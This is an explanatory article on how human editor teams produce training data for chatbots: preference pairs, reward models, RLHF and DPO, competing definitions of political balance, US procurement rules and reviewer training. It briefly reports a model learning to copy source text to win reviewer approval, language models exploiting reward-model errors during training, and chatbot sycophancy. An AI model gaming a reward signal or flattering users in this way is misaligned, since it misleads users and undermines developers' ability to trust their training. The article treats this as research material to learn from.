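# Human editor teams as a source of training data for balanced and accurate AI answers

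## How human judgments train a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. A model that can continue text plausibly does not necessarily answer questions well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model needs information about the misconception, but it should not present it as true in half of its answers.

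AI companies pay people to judge and correct the model's answers, then train it further on the results. Some companies collect these judgments from lightly trained online workers. Others use teams of reviewers who work from written guidelines and check one another. Reviewers who also rewrite answers are doing something close to an editor's job. Companies that use such teams hope that careful judgments will make the model's answers more accurate, and fairer on questions where people are divided.

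*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media based on leaked OpenAI documents, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's answers. Part of the aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as a person. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

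The summary step in that routine matters because the reviewer is never the person who asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that a reviewer's reading of a request could differ from what the user meant. An error can therefore enter before anyone has compared two answers.

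### Written answers, preference pairs and rewrites

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. A reviewer can write an answer from scratch, and developers then fine-tune the model to imitate it. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that each successive word of the reviewer's answer becomes more probable given that question. This method can introduce material the model would never have generated, but the basic version counts every word equally, so a wrong figure matters no more than a changed adjective. Writing answers is also slow, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

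A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the reviewer judged better. For example, answer A might describe both the studies that found job losses from higher minimum wages and the studies that found little effect, while answer B states flatly that higher minimum wages destroy jobs. If the reviewer picks A, training moves the model towards A and away from B, but the pair doesn't record why A was chosen. The reviewer may have preferred its balance, its tone or its greater length. If both answers misreport the same study, nothing in the pair corrects the error.

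A rewrite is an editor's corrected version of a model's answer. The editor might keep most of the answer, soften an unqualified claim and add missing evidence. Developers can fine-tune on the rewrite as they would on any written answer. They can also pair it with the original and label the rewrite as better. Such a pair is much more precise than an ordinary one because the two texts differ only where the editor made changes.

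A related method uses the editor's notes and leaves the rewriting to the model. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person criticises an answer, the model generates several revisions, and a scoring function selects the one that best incorporates the criticism. The developers then fine-tune the model on the selected revisions. In a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded only 38.5% of the time and the smallest about 1%.

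### Turning preferences into scores

No company can pay a person to judge every answer a model produces during training. The usual substitute is a reward model: a second model, trained on human judgments, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how well reviewers would rate it. The Bradley–Terry formula connects those numbers to preference pairs:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

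Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the predicted probability that a reviewer would choose A is 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 0.82. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

Training works in the opposite direction, from recorded choices to scores. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the reviewer's actual choice. If the reviewer chose A, the loss is about 0.20 and the scores hardly change. If the reviewer chose B, the loss is about 1.70 and training pushes on the gap between the scores about four and a half times as strongly. Judgments that the model assigned a low probability therefore have more influence, which is useful when the reviewer has spotted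 a fabricated statistic but also amplifies mistakes, such as a tired reviewer clicking the wrong button.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would yield the same 82%, so a reward model's scale has no natural zero. A high score means that reviewers would probably prefer this answer to the alternatives, not that it is true or fair. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, accordingly advises testing factual accuracy separately from preference. Rating guidelines can even let other qualities outweigh accuracy. Search Engine Land reported that, under leaked Apple guidelines for rating digital assistants, an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it served the user better.

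The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that the reviewer had a preference to record. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about. A click from a reviewer with no real preference looks the same in the data as a considered judgment.

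### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The InstructGPT project is old now, but its sequence of steps is still the one that most descriptions follow:

1. Reviewers wrote model answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
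2. For a larger set of about 33,000 prompts, reviewers ranked between four and nine answers to each. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, because each answer has a place above or below every other.
3. The developers trained a reward model on those pairs, using the loss described above.
4. The language model generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts with no human ratings attached. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

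Developers can then collect comparisons on the improved model's answers and go round again from the second step.

A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so training the language model to score well in the last step will push it towards answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score. The penalty is a constant β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become than it was under the fine-tuned model from step one. If β is 0.5, purely for illustration, and answer A, with its score of 2.0, has become 20 times more probable, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 20, or about 1.5. This reduces A's score to about 0.5, no more than answer B would receive at its original probability.

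The reward model often makes mistakes. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their reviewers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by reviewers in the training group and 69.6% of the choices made by those left out. Some of the errors arose because reviewers disagreed with one another, and no single score can reproduce conflicting choices. The method still worked, in that reviewers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

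A model also learns from human judgments when they reward something nobody intended. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the developers asked reviewers of summaries only to make sure that the summaries were accurate. Reviewers came to favour sentences copied whole from the source, which were likely to be accurate, and after 60,000 judgments the model had learned to copy. The reviewers had followed their instructions, which did not tell them to mark down copying.

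Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues replaced each score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model. They then trained the language model directly to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

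DPO also shows why a light rewrite is so informative. If the original answer and the editor's version share their first forty words, those words contribute equally to both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so training acts only on the text from the editor's first change onward.

### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

A company can use human judgments for measurement or for training. In measurement, it combines ratings into a score for how well a system performs and compares that score with last month's or a competitor's, without changing the model's weights. In training, the ratings, rankings or rewrites go into a dataset that software uses to compute changes to the weights.

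Watching reviewers work will not reveal whether their judgments are being used to train a model or to evaluate one. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 2020 project at OpenAI, people compared summaries to produce training data for a reward model. To evaluate the finished models, OpenAI gave people a nearly identical task, comparing the models' summaries with summaries written by humans.

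Companies often describe the work as measurement. In late 2024 Google told TechCrunch, in a statement that Android Authority reprinted, that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. Apple gave a similar account in 2025, when Politico reported on about 200 people in Barcelona doing annotation work for its models. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Apple replied that it trains its own models and works with outside vendors "to evaluate them". Apple's description of its training data mentions labels that human reviewers add by hand, but its examples are captions and transcriptions, not ratings of answers.

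Such statements can be accurate even when reviewers have a good deal of influence. A company might have three candidate versions of a model and release whichever one reviewers rate highest. The ratings would not change any model's weights, but they would determine which version the public gets. The word "directly" in Google's statement is compatible with that arrangement. Anyone reading a company's account therefore needs to find out both whether the records enter a training set and whether the scores decide between versions. Rewrites suggest that the records are used for training, since a company that wants only a score has little reason to pay for corrected text.

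The distinction matters because a careless rating in a measurement exercise produces a wrong number, which a second exercise can correct, while a careless rating in training affects the model itself. The worst case is a slant shared by both. If the same people produce the training data and then grade the result, the model will score well because it shares their slant. InstructGPT's team of about 40 contractors did both jobs, although the developers told them to put helpfulness first in training and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues also hired reviewers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is decent evidence that the result didn't depend on the quirks of the original contractors, but weaker evidence against a leaning common to both groups, who came from the same vendors.

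### What makes a team different from a crowd

A crowd can produce written answers, preference pairs and rewrites, as can an editor team, but the team works differently. Its members train before their judgments count, and they follow guidelines on questions such as whether an answer about the minimum wage must mention studies on both sides. They stay long enough to learn from their mistakes and remember how the team settled the last hard case. Someone else on the team checks at least part of their work. The 2020 summarisation project moved in this direction when it hired a few contractors instead of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. According to a summary of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the aim was to improve the quality of the data.

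Each of these features also makes the reviewers more alike. Whether that helps depends on the reviewers' purpose, which developers seldom state.

### Three roles for a reviewer

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that human reviewers could have in training a model. In the extension model, reviewers apply the system designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence model, reviewers provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or what a community believes. In the authority model, reviewers have the authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the population, much as a small legislature would.

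In the minimum wage example, two reviewers read answer A. One marks it as fair, and the other marks it as slanted because it gives more space to the studies that found job losses.

When two reviewers disagree and their job is to extend the designers' judgment, at least one has misread what the designers want. A supervisor can check the guidelines or ask the designers, who can overrule both reviewers. If the reviewers are giving evidence about a fact, such as whether the answer reports the studies correctly, at least one is wrong, and the remedy is a reviewer who knows labour economics. If they are giving evidence about what the public regards as fair, neither has to be wrong. A 60–40 split in a representative pool is the finding, and recording only the majority's view would lose that information. Under the authority model, the reviewers have cast opposing votes, and what matters is whether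 the voters represent the people affected and whether the counting rule is fair.

The two readers of answer A may simply define "fair" differently. One may take it to mean equal space, and the other space in proportion to the evidence. They might agree completely about the answer once somebody defined the word. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate this problem with the word "helpful", which one reviewer takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

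Coyne recommends different roles for different tasks. Evidence suits questions about facts, such as whether a stated medication dose is correct, and questions about community standards, such as whether a lyric is offensive. Extension is enough for a chatbot's tone, because that is largely up to the company. Coyne favours authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

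That last recommendation is awkward for editor teams. Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined, because authority requires independent reviewers, and designers remove that independence when they select like-minded reviewers, train them on worked examples or overrule them when they stray. An editor team typically does most of these things on purpose. It can still serve accuracy well, since designers may simply want their reviewers to find out what is true, and Coyne accepts that combination. By this argument, the team can apply a rule about balance to a contested political question but has no authority to choose the rule.

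A company might reply that the choice should be its own. Coyne partly agrees, because companies have a reputational interest in how their models talk to users, and extension keeps responsibility for harm with the developer. A middle course is Collective Constitutional AI, a method in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Editors could apply guidelines from such a group in the same way, and their training and cross-checks would then serve the public's judgment instead of the company's.

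## Writing the rules for balance, accuracy and ethics

Reviewers can't apply a word like "fair" until someone has written down what it means. Guidelines define such words by splitting a broad aim into questions narrow enough for two reviewers to answer in the same way. This is fairly easy for accuracy and harder for ethics. Balance has three serious definitions, and reviewers using different ones can prefer different answers from the same pair.

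### Accuracy: truth and support

A user in Cardiff asks a chatbot whether prescriptions are free. It answers that patients in the UK pay a charge for each item, and links to an official page about the charge. The answer is wrong, because Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have abolished the charge. The page doesn't support the answer either, because it covers only England. Often an answer has only one of these faults. A chatbot can give a correct figure but link to a page that doesn't contain it, or accurately repeat a page that is five years out of date.

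A reviewer can check whether a source supports a claim by opening the link and reading it. Checking whether the claim is true requires looking for better sources than the one cited, and may require knowledge of the subject. If guidelines tell reviewers to score only truth, training will reward correct answers even when their links don't support them, while scoring only support will reward answers that faithfully repeat bad sources.

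Journalists from 22 public broadcasters scored sourcing and accuracy separately when they evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. A single combined score would have hidden that sourcing was weaker than accuracy. The EBU also reported separately on direct quotations, on distinguishing opinion from fact, and on editorialising.

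Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, divided the work differently in its 2026 benchmark. Its team put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The team scored these answers by hand on five criteria. Factuality means that claims are verifiably correct and represent the evidence properly. Transparency means that the answer cites sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion. Timeliness means that the answer is current. Consistency means that the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings. Civic responsibility means that answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

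Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Attribution was uneven. In a few cases a chatbot clearly failed on consistency, including one where it stopped giving a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions about one country can't establish how common these errors are, but the answers show which errors a rating form should cover.

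Some of the rules won't fit on an ordinary rating form. A reviewer who reads one answer once can't see that the chatbot answered differently the day before. Training data can also go out of date. A reviewer's choice can be right in March and wrong in June because the government has changed the policy, but the preference pair stays in the dataset.

### Ethics: harm, stereotypes and moral advice

OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's reviewers defined harm broadly, to include physical, psychological and social harm to people as well as damage to property, the environment and institutions. Reviewers could not apply so broad a definition directly, so the instructions listed examples. An answer should not denigrate members of a group or use biased language about them, threaten or abuse anyone, contain sexual or violent material the user didn't ask for, or give bad real-world advice. A reviewer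 can check for most of these by reading the answer, but spotting bad advice requires knowing what good advice would be.

Some true statements about groups resemble stereotypes, so guidelines need a more precise rule than "no biased language". They can allow sourced claims about a group and mark down assumptions about an individual. For example, an answer could state, with a source, that most American nurses are women, but editors would mark it down for assuming that the nurse in a user's story is a woman.

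Guidelines also have to settle how much ethics counts when it conflicts with other criteria. Which?, the British consumer organisation, scored chatbots out of 20 on each of accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and "ethical responsibility", so an answer could score nothing for ethics and still get 80 out of 100. InstructGPT's final evaluations instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An answer that was less truthful or harmless than another could win only if the difference was slight, it was much more helpful, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. A dangerous but well-written answer could therefore lose under this rule even if it scored fairly well under the points system.

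Moral advice is harder still, since the user may want a view. Under the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, the model should generally answer moral questions with context, such as laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. The exception was a clear conflict with fundamental human rights, such as genocide or slavery, which the model should call wrong. But people can also object to detachment. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large American survey of political answers in which some people disliked seeing an AI apply cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which they felt was dehumanising.

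### Describing the positions and taking none

Researchers disagree on whether balance and neutrality are the same thing. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* treats them as separate dimensions. Each definition below is a proposal for what a fair answer to a contested question looks like.

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, gives the plainest rule for balance, which is that a neutral writer lays out all sides of a disputed question without "asserting, implying, or insinuating" that any one of them is correct. OpenAI gave its reviewers much the same rule in ChatGPT's early days. In a February 2023 post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, OpenAI responded to complaints about politically biased answers. It quoted "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance, and stated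 that reviewers should not favour any political group. The company met its reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify the rules.

OpenAI released part of the guidelines with the post. They were three pages long and dated from July 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue* (2023). On a controversial topic, the model should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, but should not side with a party or judge a group good or bad. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the model should write one.

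This definition can lead to false equivalence. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture*, a Substack essay, notes that critics of neutrality worried about equal airtime for fringe views, and that many people believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversy altogether. Chatbots can have both problems. A model will learn to say very little if its guidelines penalize slant but not evasion.

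Sanger would reply that a neutral writer represents the state of the debate. An answer about whether vaccines cause autism can therefore report that researchers overwhelmingly reject the idea. But on a strict reading of this definition, it still can't say that vaccines don't cause autism, which is what a worried parent needs to know. The better defence is to keep the definition for disputes about values and apply the accuracy rules to the rest. Somebody then has to sort the questions, and many involve disputes about both values and facts.

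Sanger concedes that perfect neutrality is probably impossible in practice and would settle for "good enough". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible and not always desirable. The February 2025 Model Spec had already moved some way from the 2022 rule. It told the model to describe significant views fairly, particularly those backed by reliable sources, an approach close to Wikipedia's.

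### Weighting views by their sources

Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy, editors cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, rather than giving every view equal time. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the policy as saying that editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions, and should prefer non-judgmental language. When one side is factually wrong, editors following this policy should state the fact and give the mistaken view only as much room as reliable sources give it.

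Critics can answer that this only shifts the dispute to the list of reliable sources. Stray and colleagues note that people hold different values about which sources and methods are credible, so a user who distrusts universities will see the weights as slanted. Evidence also can't settle questions of values, such as how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay.

Wikipedia deals with this by having editors argue in public until a text settles, which can take a long time. Over three years, the article on "clean coal technology" contained 39 distinct facts and 142 rewrites of them, according to research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite. They also cite an estimate that 40% of Wikipedia edits go on coordination between editors. A reviewer with a queue of chatbot answers doesn't have time to debate each one at such length. A team can agree on its sources in advance and keep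 a record of hard cases, but users never see its discussions, whereas anyone can read Wikipedia's.

### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley proposed a standard he calls maximum equal approval. Under this standard, the best answer to a controversial question is one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side saying so.

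Stray first rejects the idea of an AI that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train one by using shifts in people's voting intentions as the feedback signal. But the model would learn to withhold the facts and arguments most likely to change people's minds, even when people ought to change them.

The formal version has two steps. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. The first step discards any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, written P. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap:

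$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The order of the steps matters. An evasive answer that 30% of each side likes has perfectly equal approval, but the first step eliminates it if 65% of one side and 62% of the other like another answer.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American policy questions, including abortion and gun control. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and generated 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The main question was whether they approved of the answer, and the researchers converted the responses to a score from 0 to 1. Responses to separate questions about fairness, bias and inclusion correlated strongly with this score.

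On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The most successful answers came from GPT 5.4 when the researchers told it to write a short paragraph for each side and end with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs. These answers averaged 0.68 with people on the more conservative side and 0.69 with people on the more liberal side, and they won on 60% of issues. Without the instruction, GPT 5.4 averaged 0.60 and 0.72. Grok's default answers were nearly even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but reached the frontier on only 5% of issues.

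On average, people's approval of a balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. The drop was much larger on abortion, at 26% among conservatives. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

One objection is that people can approve of something false. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, measures slant through users' perceptions. According to the school, he concedes that what users find neutral may not be factually correct.

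Stray and colleagues reply, first, that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, and second, that if an answer contains a misleading argument, the other side will rate it down and so push the winning answer away from that argument. They leave the second claim to future work, and their survey can't settle it because they chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. There is reason to doubt the claim, because if most people on one side believe something false, an answer that plainly says it's false will lose their approval, and a vaguer answer will keep more of it. The other side's objections might make the winning answer more accurate, but not fully accurate.

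Another objection is that equal treatment of unequal groups preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues answer that the smaller side is often the weaker one, and equal approval gives it more weight than a headcount would. They add that people often disagree about which side has the power, and that favouring either side would drive the other to other sources of information.

The rules also have to define which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for k positions, any sufficiently like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population should have one. With room for four, that means a quarter of the population. This keeps out fringe views without anyone judging their merits, but it would also keep out a correct view held by 2% of the public, even if that 2% included nearly every specialist. Stray and colleagues think suppressing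 harmful ideas that pass the threshold is usually worse than including them, because factions shut out of democratic processes tend to attack democracy. They make an exception for cases such as imminent incitement to violence.

Maximum equal approval is also hard for an editor team to apply, because measuring it requires a survey of people whose positions are known. A reviewer working alone can count paragraphs or check sources, but can only guess how the survey would turn out. The definition is therefore better suited to testing a team's rules than to being one of them.

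### One question under all three definitions

Here are two invented answers to the question of whether the US should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The even answer consists of two paragraphs of equal length, one with supporters' arguments about poverty and low pay and one with opponents' arguments about lost jobs and higher prices. The weighted answer is mostly about research. It says that most studies of past increases found small effects on employment, that $15 would go beyond past experience in low-wage regions, and that predictions of heavy job losses therefore have weaker support but could turn out right. This example assumes that the weighted answer summarises reliable sources correctly and that a survey produced the approval figures below.

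| Definition | Even answer | Weighted answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the positions, take none | Gives no verdict | Calls one side's prediction weaker | Even |
| Weight views by reliable sources | Gives a weaker claim equal space | Gives space in line with the research | Weighted |
| Maximum equal approval | 66% of supporters, 62% of opponents | 78% of supporters, 41% of opponents | Even |

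Neither answer has higher approval on both sides, so both stay on the frontier, and the even answer wins because its gap is 4 points and the weighted answer's is 37. A small rewrite could change that result. Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the weighted answer about towns where $15 is close to the typical wage, and its approval becomes 76% among supporters and 70% among opponents. The weighted answer now has higher approval on both sides, so the even answer drops out at the first step. The weighted answer wins on approval even though its gap, now 6 points, is still wider than the even answer's and it still breaks the first definition.

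Suppose the even answer includes, among the opponents' points, a claim that no American state has ever had a $15 minimum wage, when several have. Under the first definition, the writer may just have described what some opponents say. Wikipedia's policy would not allow this, because it treats a settled fact as a matter of opinion. In a survey, some supporters would object, but many people wouldn't know the claim is false. A team can avoid this problem by checking accuracy first and scoring balance only for answers that pass.

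### Rules from the US government

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), signed on 23 July, tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

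A reviewer could work from the first principle. The second prohibits something but leaves unclear whether a neutral answer gives equal space, follows the evidence or satisfies both sides. It is also much clearer about DEI than about any other set of ideas. Because of the word "intentionally", the ban would seem not to cover a slant that reviewers introduce without meaning to. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, and published reviewer guidelines might well qualify.

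In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explained how agencies should apply the order. The memo restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

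The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that included the "unbiased AI principles". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that technology companies objected to several parts of the draft, including the principles. The final clause mostly drops the term, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government can still test the model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, an immediate change to the agency's purchasing rules, and *GSA Releases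 Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

The Pentagon took the opposite position the next day. In a 20 October memo, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language to enforce the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company selling one model to both kinds of buyer may need reviewer guidelines that satisfy both texts. Political pressure can also influence guidelines without a contract. Politico's disputed 2025 report attributed changes at Apple to such pressure.

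### Applying a written rule

Wikipedia's neutrality rules are public and unusually detailed, so they make a good test of how much a written definition can help. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked three language models to classify 300 passages from Wikipedia edits as biased or neutral. Editors had flagged half of the passages as biased, and the other half were the editors' corrected versions. The models were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best prompt reached only 64%. Including the policy's text in the prompt made no significant difference.

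The models also made opposite kinds of errors. GPT-3.5 called 83% of passages biased when given no examples, and 59% when given ten earlier decisions by editors. Mistral Medium tended to call passages neutral. These models are old, and current ones may do much better. People find the task hard too. In an earlier experiment that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, humans picked out the biased word only 37% of the time.

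Rewriting seemed to go better. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many other changes, some to grammar and style. Crowd workers then compared the two versions without knowing who had written which. They judged the AI's version more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the extra polish influenced the workers, though they also found cases where the AI had arguably applied the policy more faithfully than the editors.

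A model trained on the crowd workers' choices would learn to rewrite heavily, while one trained on the Wikipedia editors' corrections would learn to cut a few loaded words and leave the rest alone.

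## Choosing reviewers and recording their ratings and rewrites

AI companies often find reviewers through outside firms. For its 2020 work on summaries, OpenAI recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Some of its current reviewers work for Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train AI systems. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the others' work.

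On a well-run team, applicants take a screening test, study the guidelines and practise on items with known answers. They then review real AI answers and get feedback as they go.

### Screening

InstructGPT's reviewers sometimes had to judge controversial prompts, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. They designed a test for both, in which applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already labelled. The researchers favoured applicants whose labels matched their own. This is a sensible way to hire people who will extend the developers' judgment, but it also turns away some who would have noticed what the developers missed.

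The screening test doesn't seem to have made reviewers more consistent with one another. The extra reviewers who produced no training data did not take it, yet they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% in the screened group. People chosen for sensitivity may notice more problems and so have more to disagree about. The groups may also have judged different answers, so I consider the gap weak evidence.

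### Training, test items and feedback

OpenAI learned the value of training reviewers from its 2019 project, in which reviewers came to favour summaries copied from the source. The researchers thought those summaries were poor. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the model between batches, which left time to catch a misunderstanding before the model learned it. They also worked much more closely with the reviewers, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and commenting regularly on their performance.

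Stiennon and colleagues wanted reviewers to judge summaries as the researchers would. They defined a good summary "according to our judgments", trained every reviewer to agree with those judgments, and monitored agreement throughout the project. On a sample of comparisons, reviewers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given margins of error of two and four points, these rates are about the same. Training could hardly have achieved more, because a reviewer who agreed with one researcher 95% of the time would have been copying that researcher's quirks.

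Supervisors can monitor agreement by mixing test items with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary queue. Accuracy is easy to test this way, because a supervisor can change a date in a correct answer and see who notices. But when the item tests balance, the "known" answer is only the supervisor's ruling, and a reviewer who fails the item may have a reasonable objection to it.

Short tests are also unreliable. If reviewers need 15 out of 20 to pass, someone who is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing, and someone who is right only 60% of the time has about a one in eight chance of passing. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, the better reviewer's chance of failing falls to about 9%, and the weaker reviewer's chance of passing falls to well under 1%. A team therefore learns much more from many test items spread over several weeks than from a short entrance exam.

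Feedback works best when it includes the reason for a ruling, since the reviewer can then apply the same reasoning to other cases. Posting the ruling in a shared chat room lets all the reviewers see it. But each new ruling makes the older data slightly out of date, because reviewers understood the rules differently when they made those judgments. Storing the guideline version with each rating lets the developers find the affected items later.

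### What a rating contains

InstructGPT's reviewers ranked answers, and when they evaluated the models, they also scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether the answer contained made-up information, harmful advice, an opinion or a moral judgment. A developer who wants balanced answers can learn more from the question about opinions than from a ranking, which combines an answer's handling of opinion with all its other qualities.

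The form originally asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because reviewers had to guess how somebody would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violence. Most of these problems were so rare that the ratings couldn't show a significant difference between models. To measure a rare fault, a team has to choose prompts likely to provoke it.

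Reviewers could also skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. This saved them from guessing, but the requests that were hardest to interpret were then the least likely to get a human judgment.

Ranking several answers at once produces pairs quickly, but the pairs aren't independent. If a reviewer ranks nine answers and misreads one, the mistake can affect all eight pairs that include it. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training data that didn't carry over to new answers. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. The number of pairs in a dataset can therefore be much larger than the number of independent human judgments.

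### Project Lily

The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily choose their tasks from a dashboard. They summarise each user's request before they rate ChatGPT's answers. Some tasks include the whole conversation. According to a guide that Cox saw, an excellent answer understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

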